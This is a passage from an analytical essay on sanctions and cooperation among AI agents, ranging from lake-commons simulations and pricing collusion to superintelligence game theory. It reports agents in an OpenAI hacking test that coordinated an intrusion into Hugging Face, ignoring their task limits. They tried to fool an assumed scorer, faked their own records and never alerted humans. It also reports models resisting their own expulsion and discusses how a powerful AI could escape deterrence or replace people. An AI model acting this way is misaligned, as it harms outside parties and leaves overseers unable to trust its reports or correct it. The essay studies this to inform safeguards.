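In the harshest condition, 28 units would feed exactly four agents, so removing one agent early would have left enough for the rest. The agents often proposed laws to remove members but almost never passed them. Of 2,171 proposals across the three conditions, 16.9 per cent would have removed a member named in the preview. Only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposals to limit catches.

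Many of these laws deserved to fail, since 91 of the 118 that named someone in the harshest condition would have removed two or more members at once, often including the law's author. The vote was also only part of the problem. When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a majority, every law that removed a member took effect, but only 15 per cent of runs avoided starvation.

The form of the ballot had a large effect. Rehm asked eight models to vote on different versions of a law from an earlier run. When the law would remove an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, and the preview therefore showed nobody leaving, support rose to 55 per cent. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most of them had noticed it. Adding a line that named the future victim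 reduced support to 33 per cent. An immediate removal that the preview described only as "1 agent" got 15 per cent, so the delay had more effect than leaving out the name.

Most of these laws removed a member because the group had more members than it could feed, and the removed agent had not necessarily done anything wrong. The low rate of approval therefore doesn't show that agents would shield an offender, and one test suggests they would not. When the prompt said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a previous warning, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, because the law on the ballot met none of these requirements. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. The larger drop may reflect a concern for fair procedure, or the models may simply have followed the stated requirements as instructions.

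### How firmly agents resist removal

Losses last longer in Rehm's simulation than in the public goods games because savings carry over from round to round. An agent that pays a fine is therefore closer to running out of savings and having to leave. Most of the models also voted as if their own removal were a real loss. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, supported 85 per cent of its own laws when the preview named another agent, but only 3 per cent when it named Qwen's own agent.

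Adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to remove most of this resistance. In the harshest condition, agents accepted their own expulsion in 34 per cent of votes with no added sentence, 91 per cent with a sentence about their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with one about acting in their own interest. The threat of expulsion deters an agent only if it prefers to stay, and in these models that preference depended on a sentence in the prompt. Outside an experiment, the principal usually writes the prompt, so a principal that profits from an agent's violations could make the agent indifferent to expulsion, intentionally or not.

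Two other changes helped the groups more than giving one agent the power to legislate. When Rehm let the models reason at length, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the group had removed members in all 11 successful runs. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that reasoning makes models worse at cooperation, at least for the newer models Rehm tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. However, the tasks differ. An agent in the public goods game gains from free-riding, while an agent in Rehm's simulation also depends on the lake surviving.

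The other change was to start the group with a common reserve of 100 units. The lake eventually supplied 7 units a round less than five agents needed, so the reserve could have covered the shortfall for 14 rounds. The success rate was again 27.5 per cent, but all five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. Proposals to remove members almost disappeared. Most runs still failed because the agents had to pass a law before they could use the reserve, and many groups overfished in the meantime.

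### Designing the institution around the agents

The evidence so far favours sanctions applied by a common authority over those that agents impose individually. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose building such an authority into the systems where agents work. Their proposal centres on a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Humans and AI agents would both help enforce it. The system would monitor agents while they work and use rewards and sanctions to make following the rules each agent's best choice.

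The proposal is mainly theoretical, though a companion paper applies it to markets in which firms choose how much to produce. Lee reports that in this kind of market, a prompt that banned collusion did not prevent it, but outside enforcement did.

The proposal's own premises make penalties hard to set. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training may give capable models goals that their developers neither intended nor know about. A designer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't calculate how large a penalty has to be, or know whether a fine would penalize the agent at all. In the public goods game with four players, for example, a free-rider gains 12 tokens, so a fine of 13 should deter it. But the same fine may be too small if the agent gives half its weight to tokens and half to finishing the task quickly.

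Their paper also offers a partial answer. It cites the argument that resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent with long-term plans would have a reason to avoid losing computing power or access, even if it had no interest in money. Restricting what an agent can do next is therefore a better candidate for a universal penalty than deducting points. But the same argument implies that the agent would have a reason to evade monitoring and to resist the people who could shut it down. Restitution and limits on access protect others even when they fail to deter.

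In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should test models together with the institution they work in, because agents that behave well individually can still do harm as a group. They call for institutions that make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than for more punishment. They also want researchers to test how a group repairs cooperation after it breaks down, and to vary the resource, the mix of agents and the way sanctions work, since a sanction that succeeds in one setting may fail in another.

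Ye and Steinhardt's reputation formula shows how much it can matter whether penalties are proportionate and reversible. When k is 3, a new agent that files one mistaken report needs six upheld reports to regain its starting reputation of 2/3, compared with two under the simpler formula. After two mistakes it needs 18, compared with four. In a run of 15 rounds, an honest agent that was wrong twice would have to file more than one upheld report a round to recover. That requires a steady supply of real violations, so the agent has fewer chances to regain trust when the group behaves better. The penalties that discourage persistent liars can therefore silence honest agents too.

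## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Many firms let software set their prices, and AI companies send programs to collect text from websites that others pay to run. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company on their own initiative. In such cases it is often unclear whether the software or the firm running it made the harmful choice.

### Petrol, online shops and rents

The best-known evidence on prices comes from a 2024 paper by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In an earlier version of the study, from 2020, the estimated rise was 28 per cent and did not begin until about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

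The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices. Stations might also adopt the software because their local market is changing, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

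The most informative part of the result is that margins rose only when both stations had the software. If it simply matched prices to demand more closely, a station should have benefited from adopting it alone. The result therefore suggests that the two programs' responses to each other weakened competition. The delay of a year would fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, as Q-learning programs do in simulations, but it would also fit managers who gradually adjusted the settings. The researchers could see only the prices, so they couldn't tell which happened.

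The sellers' own role is easier to see on Amazon, where a 2022 study by Musolff, cited by Lee, found pricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Many sellers use simple rules, such as staying just below the cheapest rival. Two such rules would drive the price down until one seller reached its minimum. Musolff found that some sellers therefore added a rule that regularly raised the price again, which could lead rivals' programs to raise their prices too. This evidence shows that automated rules can soften competition, but because a person can choose the strategy and have the program carry it out, it doesn't show that the programs learned on their own that high prices are profitable.

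Software can also raise prices by reacting quickly. Lee describes research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when some had faster pricing technology than others. A shop that cuts its price gains customers only until its rivals respond. If they respond within an hour instead of a week, the shop has 1/168 of the time to profit from the cut, and so less reason to make it. Software can have this effect without planning ahead or aiming to punish anyone.

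RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it confidential lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using rivals' confidential data when recommending a rent, would train its models on confidential data only if it was at least 12 months old, and would accept a court-appointed monitor. It would not pay a fine or admit wrongdoing.

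Stigler's theory explains why such data matter, since a cartel has to know who has cut prices. Suppose rivals discover a cut only after L rounds. The cheat earns T instead of R in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation under grim trigger becomes

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and monthly rounds, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 when rivals notice a defection after one month to about 0.94 when they notice after twelve. But a landlord that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.99, so a delay of that length alone would not make collusion impossible. The allegation is also that landlords and a software company shared information, which is weak evidence about whether a pricing agent would collude on its own.

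### Programs that use up other people's servers

AI companies run crawlers, programs that download web pages to train models or answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. Bots (automated programs of all kinds) accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. Crawler traffic is more expensive because people tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can keep ready on nearby servers, while crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres.

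This resembles overuse of a commons, since each company keeps the text it collects while Wikimedia bears most of the cost. Unlike the lake in GovSim, the servers have an owner. Wikimedia can buy more capacity, block crawlers it recognises, or sell companies a separate data feed.

A typical crawler downloads what its operator tells it to, as fast as the operator allows. The people who set those limits weigh the benefit against the cost, so the figures are evidence about companies' incentives but almost no evidence about whether an AI agent would choose restraint.

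### A message board among isolated agents

The attack of July 2026 is different because the agents chose it themselves, against their instructions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had left for one another.

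The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and a specified weakness in it, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly cut off from the rest. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal service, and on the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

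Agents with tasks that no model has ever solved were the most likely to end up on the board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents also had a commons of their own, the package service. Similar agents had used it heavily in earlier tests, and on 4 July their traffic made it unavailable. Neither report suggests that any agent wanted or expected this, so it looks more like poor foresight than a conflict of interest. On the new board, one agent found the main list of messages too long to use, so it created a mailbox for itself and asked others to write to it there. Others copied the idea. Nobody had to enforce this convention, because an agent that used mailboxes found its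 own messages more easily.

### What the agents hoped to gain

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so instead of simply submitting the flag, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about how the scorer worked.

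Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
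| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. It powered about 5 per cent of the agents, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the rest. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

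Disqualification was a weak threat for most of these agents. Let s be an agent's chance of passing honestly and p the chance that the scorer catches it cheating. If disqualification is the only penalty, cheating gives a better chance of passing whenever 1 − p > s. A detection rate above one half is therefore enough to deter an agent that has an even chance of passing honestly. But an agent with an impossible task will fail if it is honest (s = 0), so cheating improves its chances unless detection is certain.

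An agent has a reason to lower p by hiding what it did, and many agents tried. At least 20 per cent of those in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking the output of some of their actions, though only in small tests. They said they aimed to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people.

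The agents made all this effort because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. This was hard for the agents to discover because each one stopped running when it submitted its answer and could not tell the others whether it had passed. Given what they believed, it made sense to look for information about the scorer, but many had no clear idea how Hugging Face could provide it and joined the attack hoping to find something useful. The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task, so they had reason to think OpenAI did not want them to get a score this way.

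### Cooperation that harmed outsiders

The agents cooperated better than most of those in the experiments. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes before they ran out of time. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents free-riding by working only on their own tasks while urging others to do research useful to everyone. The agents did, however, prefer work that would also help with their own tasks.

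One reason is that the agents were not competing, since a pass for one did not lower another's score. An agent that shared a discovery lost only the time it took to write the message, whereas sellers who share a customer list lose business to each other.

Some contributions required a much greater sacrifice. To learn how the test system worked, the group needed agents to try things that could crash their own runs or make their tasks impossible to complete. Other agents looked for volunteers, mostly among those that had little time left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Such agents would sacrifice little by volunteering. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and creates 0.3 for the others. It will volunteer if it values another agent's pass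 at more than a fifteenth of its own.

The agents' reasoning included both sides of this calculation. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated to give up its chance, but agreed after concluding that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another had proposed a way to collect information from the scorer, but removed its own version minutes before submitting because it might spoil its result for too little benefit. A third promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. When another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others, the third agent appears to have given in.

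The third agent was under pressure but faced no threat, and it could have broken its promise without losing anything. If it went ahead, it must have done so because it cared about the group or about keeping promises. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents that valued the group's payoff did better at preserving a lake, but in this case similar concern for the group made the agents more dangerous to a company outside it.

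The agents may have helped one another largely out of habit, which is a simpler explanation than calculation. OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it reviewed earlier training, it found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate without permission and that training had reinforced this.

### Refusals, vetoes and silence

Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In an experiment by Ozer and colleagues, some models similarly cheated more after a teammate admitted to cheating.

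Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. A second agent had gained the power to restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, but continued with the rest of the attack.

In one case, an agent's objection stopped another agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The agent that wanted to send the email had first invited the others to consent or object, and one objected that it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack itself, so even agents that were breaking rules could hold one another to some of them.

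Besides the veto, the agents had invented conventions for asking others to hold off from a shared task and for claiming ownership of one. These conventions worked when the others were willing and had time to respond. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had replaced its files despite its request to hold off. In its reasoning, it planned to restore them and post a veto but did not mention penalizing the agent responsible.

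No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to hacking or other misconduct. Some decided that it was not their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. In another case, an agent that noticed a leaked private key posted a warning on the message board, apparently treating the board as the proper authority. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained to work as an organisation had also stopped reporting a cyberattack, but they did refuse to join it.

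Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent penalising another for misconduct. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because punishment was not among the 12 kinds of behaviour they searched for systematically. A penalty would also have been hard to impose. Agents could ignore one another's messages, but none controlled the others' scores. Until the last day, they could not be sure who had written a message. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. The agents used the signatures to confirm that instructions were genuine, though signatures also make it possible to hold an agent responsible for what it says.

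### What might have prevented it

OpenAI attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Agents were more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer, which supports the first two causes. But agents that run for longer also have more time to come across the board, so this pattern does not show that persistence changed what they were willing to do. No comparable group of agents worked without a board, which makes the effect of the messages harder to judge.

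Training had also sometimes rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

In the nearest thing to an experiment, OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that attempts to compromise other systems could become more than 100 times rarer. The findings are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, the results suggest that the agents' behavior depended heavily on the setting in which OpenAI had placed them, and that the same models could behave much better without any punishment from their peers.

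### Who bore the consequences

The attack gave agents access to 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, and the agents downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*).

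Little of what happened to the agents could have worked as a punishment. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One agent that had lost its access guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and an agent that mistakes a lockout for a technical fault has no reason to behave differently.

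OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models behind most of the activity, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. This kept the model from doing further harm, but it could not have deterred the agents, since nothing suggests they expected it.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. It repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the new board appeared.

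The later consequences fell on OpenAI as a company. In August it said it would slow development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported a new pause in the training of its latest models, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

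Public authorities have also asked OpenAI, not its agents, to explain what happened. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. A group of states wrote to the company in August, and on 24 August Alabama's attorney general announced a formal investigation. A Senate inquiry followed in September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, its questions cover earlier containment failures and the restrictions OpenAI placed on the independent investigators.

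Those restrictions also limit what outsiders can learn from the case. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to remove confidential information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The dates excluded most of the training in which the agents first learned to leave one another messages, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

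## Whether a powerful agent would have reason to fear sanctions

After the attack on Hugging Face, the two companies could still lock the agents out and shut them down. A more capable agent might be able to prevent this. If it also did not need people's cooperation, people would have no sanctions left to threaten it with.

### Equality of strength in Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes based his account of peace in *Leviathan* (1651) on the premise that people are roughly equal in strength. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret attack or by joining forces with others. A strong person therefore has as much reason as a weak one to want a common authority and obey its rules. The small bands that Boehm described fit this premise, because their members could together kill a man who tried to dominate them.

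David Hume considered a case without such equality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak in body and mind to resist mistreatment or make anyone suffer for it. Hume thought people would owe these creatures kindness but not justice, so the creatures would have no property that people had to respect. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who keep them, and the strong would gain nothing by keeping them towards creatures that could not retaliate. He added that Europeans had come to see Native Americans this way, and had then abandoned kindness as well as justice.

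In the debate about AI, people take the place of the weaker creatures. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three reasons why a much more intelligent machine might treat people well. It might gain by doing so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is likely to be enough unless designers deliberately bring it about.

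*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Fox argued that benevolence of this kind depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward. People may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). A machine that did not already value human welfare would also have little reason to start, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve the ones it has now.

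### How strength weakens the threat of lost cooperation

The discount-factor condition from the theory of repeated games shows how much difference an agent's strength can make. When a defection ends cooperation for good, an agent needs a discount factor of at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R and P are its payoffs from cheating, mutual cooperation and punishment. Let T be 5 and R be 3. An agent that manages well without the others has a higher P:

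| Payoff under punishment | Loss per round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | none | no discount factor is high enough |

An agent that cares as much about the future as the present, but does not know how long the relationship will last, meets the first row's condition if it expects at least two rounds on average. It has to expect five in the third row and about 21 in the fourth. At 3 or more, the agent does at least as well alone as by cooperating, so no threat of lost cooperation deters it.

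Sanctions deter an agent less if it is good at hiding its defections. For the agent in the third row, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.89 if the others detect half of its defections, and to 0.98 if they detect one in ten.

But strength does not always have this effect. An agent that is ten times as productive in every situation gets 50, 30 and 10 instead of 5, 3 and 1. Its threshold is still 0.5, because it gains ten times as much by cheating and loses ten times as much afterwards. A strong agent may also get more out of cooperation. If R rises from 3 to 4 while P is 2.5, the threshold falls to 0.4. Strength helps an agent escape the threat only as far as it lets the agent do without the others. Experiments with unequal punishers can't settle the question, partly because the strong players in them still needed the others' contributions.

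The others may also be able to harm a cheater directly, for example by imposing a fine, as well as refusing to cooperate. An agent whose payoff under punishment is 3 gains 2 by cheating, so at a discount factor of 0.9, a fine of more than 2.22 in the next round would deter it. Hobbes's premise concerns this kind of harm, which the weak can inflict even on someone who doesn't need them. An agent that can avoid every fine and manage without the others is in the position of the people in Hume's example.

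### When a machine would trade and when it would steal

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a machine far stronger than people and indifferent to their welfare could have reason not to take everything. In his example, a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible needs zinc, which people own, and decides whether to buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a limit on the machine's electricity or computing power, or the loss of its internet access.

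The following payoffs are made up but satisfy Thompson's assumptions:

| | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machine trades | 3 | 3 |
| Machine steals, people do nothing | 5 | −4 |
| Machine steals, people punish it | −2 | −1 if punishing is cheap, −6 if it is expensive |

If people lose 1 by punishing a theft and 4 by accepting it, they will punish it. The machine expects this, so it trades. If they lose 6 by punishing, they will accept the theft, so the machine steals. The threat of a sanction is credible when people lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it. It deters the machine if the machine would rather trade than steal and be punished. Thompson derives the condition for credibility from the model but assumes that the penalty is large enough to deter.

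He also assumes that people notice every theft. If they catch the machine only with probability q, then with these payoffs it can expect 5 − 7q from stealing, which is more than the 3 from trading when q is below about 29 per cent.

People may also leave small thefts unpunished. If they lose 1 from each theft and would lose 2 by punishing it, they will punish none, even if a hundred thefts take 100 from them. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some harm, as societies tolerate some crime when perfect enforcement would be too burdensome. But a machine could exploit this by dividing a large theft into small ones. If people can still hurt the machine, they could punish the first few thefts at a loss to show that they will punish later ones.

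### What might restrain a machine that nobody can punish

Thompson then supposes that the machine has become too strong for any government to punish. People might still be able to leave. Several equally strong machines each control an area, and people can move part of their zinc production from one to another. The local machine can steal everything, or it can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets in a round by stealing everything, K what it gets by skimming, and L what it gets in each round after people have left. The machine prefers to skim when

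δ ≥ (S − K)/(S − L).

This is the same condition as for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. So people in this version do rely on the threat of withdrawing cooperation, and that threat works only if the machine would be worse off without their cooperation.

Leaving may be harder than the model suggests. People have to take their productive capacity with them, and a machine strong enough to take everything they own could presumably stop them from going. A rival also has to treat them better than the machine they are escaping. Thompson suggests it might do so because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The local machine only has to treat people slightly better than the best rival would, so their losses depend on how the rivals behave. Rivals could also agree on how much to take from people, as a cartel agrees on what to charge buyers. In pricing experiments, language models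 sometimes kept prices high without any such agreement.

For the case where people have nowhere to go, Thompson uses an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit passing through takes everything, but a ruler who expects to tax the same people for years leaves them enough to keep producing. Olson called this an encompassing interest. The machine now chooses between taxing people and stealing everything they have. The condition is the same as before, except that L is what the machine can take from people who have lost the means or the incentive to produce. People make no choices in this version. Thompson adds that the machine might even commit itself to a fixed tax, because people who can count on keeping part of their output will produce more.

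He expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But such a machine could still have reason to take what it can now. It might expect its developer to replace it soon or a rival to seize its territory, or it might be able to invest what it takes. If invested resources grow by 25 per cent a round, a unit received next round is worth only 0.8 of a unit received now. If they double every round, it is worth 0.5.

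Thompson also uses this version to criticise a proposal to give AIs only short-term goals. Some AI safety researchers favour the proposal because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson replies that a powerful machine with short-term goals would take everything at once. Both claims could be true, because short-term goals may make a machine less likely to gain power but more dangerous if it has power anyway.

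In the last version, the machine has only one chance to steal, so it has no future income to protect. People first decide whether to produce a surplus or only what they need to live. The machine steals any surplus. If there is none, people have too little to be worth stealing, but the machine can pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. It does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the trade to the machine, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. If E is 3 and I is 2.4, β has to be at least 0.8. Thompson bases this version on the economist Peter Leeson's research into banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

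This bargain depends on producers holding back together. The model treats them as a single player, but each might hope that a small private surplus would go unnoticed. If many produced one, there would be plenty to steal.

It also depends on the machine being unable to force people to work. In his conclusion, Thompson argues that a patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these increased output, and would have no reason for pointless cruelty. But a machine that can enslave people doesn't have to pay them in advance. Even if Thompson is right that people would avoid the catastrophe he has in mind, they could still be slaves.

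### Replacing people instead of trading with them

In these models, a machine that can't be punished has reason to hold back only because it wants what people produce, but it might prefer to produce the same things without them. Thompson answers this objection in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. If a machine can use an hour of computing either to make ten units of zinc or to do engineering work worth 100 dollars, each unit of zinc costs it 10 dollars in lost engineering. If a person can make a unit by giving up other work worth 2 dollars, both gain from trading at any price between 2 and 10 dollars, even if the machine is better at everything.

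This shows that trade can benefit both sides, but it assumes that people are there and control the land they live on. People need food, space and energy that the machine could use for something else. Suppose a person produces ten units a year on a plot of land and needs four to survive, so a machine that taxes the person can get at most six. If robots on the same plot would produce 20 units a year and cost six to build and run, the machine would get 14. It would gain at least eight units a year by replacing the person, even though the person's work is still worth something. In the earlier formula, L would then be larger than K, and no discount factor would make the machine choose to tax.

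Once replacements are profitable, the long time horizon that protects people in Thompson's model can make the machine more likely to replace them. Suppose the machine gives up ten units to remove people and build what it needs to replace them, then gains one extra unit in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth nine units today, so the machine leaves people alone. For a more patient machine, with a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth 19, so it replaces them.

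Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient machine, which he says would have little reason to steal. He says it might still harm people by accident, for example through pollution, and people could then pay it to stop. But if the machine needs nothing people have, it is hard to see what they would pay with. A machine that wants their land or raw materials isn't indifferent to them. Paying would also give it a reason to threaten further harm.

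Thompson concludes that a machine would take everything only if enforcement, the option to leave and the machine's patience all failed together. If the replacement objection is right, patience protects people only while their output is worth more to the machine than the best other use of their resources. Whether it is worth more depends largely on the cost of robots and energy, which his model does not address.

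### Whether law and norms would bind machines

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has defended a related view in online debates, arguing that differences in goals do not by themselves lead to conflict. People want different things, yet most live in peace because laws and customs make theft and violence unprofitable. If the law allowed an AI to own property and trade, one with roughly human abilities that wanted only paperclips would do better by doing so than by stealing and risking deactivation. Barnett accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that wants to steal for its own sake, but he thinks such goals would be rare.

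One critic answered that an AI would compare obeying the law with breaking it and getting away with it. The right to own property would help an AI make more paperclips, but an AI that also secretly started a pandemic might make more still, since AIs don't fall ill. In the critic's example, the AI starts with 100, could double its wealth if people died, and has a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth after starting the pandemic is 120, and only a chance of detection above 50 per cent would deter it. Barnett replied that people will still control most of the physical world in the near future, and that any survivors would retaliate. This makes the crime riskier for today's AIs, but it wouldn't deter an AI that people can't catch or hurt.

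Barnett argues that in the more distant future, as people lose influence, it may become easier for AIs to harm them, but AIs will also have less reason to, because people will no longer be in their way. He compares such people to today's hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever obstruct anyone else's plans. The comparison is not very reassuring, because many hunter-gatherers lost their land to people who wanted to use it.

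He also anticipates the objection that people kill wild animals without meaning to when they clear forests. He replies that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AIs. AIs might adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, because each of them could one day be weaker than a newer AI. For this to work, the newer AIs would have to know how the older ones had treated people and reward those that had treated people well. AIs could just as easily adopt a norm that protected older AIs but not people.

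The two sides also disagreed about bargaining. Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents can usually find an agreement that both prefer to war, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose two opponents dispute 100 units, the stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning them all in a war, and each would lose 5 units by fighting. The stronger expects 85 units from war and the weaker expects 5, so both prefer any agreement that gives the weaker between 5 and 15.

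The critic objected that such an agreement can amount to extortion, and that the stronger side could demand more a few minutes later. The weaker side's share also shrinks as the gap in strength grows. If the stronger side has a 99 per cent chance of winning 100 and would lose only 1 by fighting, it expects 98 from war and will reject any agreement that leaves the weaker side more than 2. Peace is still possible, but it is worth little to the weaker side. Barnett replied that AIs would make the economy so much larger that people would probably be better off than if AIs had never existed, even after extortion. That could be true for a while, but a larger economy does not guarantee people any particular share of it.

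This stems from a disagreement about why people obey norms. The critic thinks nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect, and will shame or punish the few who don't care about norms, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. In a society of purely selfish agents, the police, judges and soldiers would be selfish too, and somebody would have to guard against them. Barnett thinks norms spread mainly because they help people achieve their goals, so AIs that face the same problems should learn similar norms.

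The experiments with people give each side some support. Students in Zurich gave up money to punish strangers they would not meet again, but the rate at which people punished cooperators varied widely between cities, which suggests that culture shapes the motive. Neither finding shows whose interests a norm among AIs would protect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept promises and shared discoveries with one another while they broke into another company's machines.

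### Agents with cooperative motives

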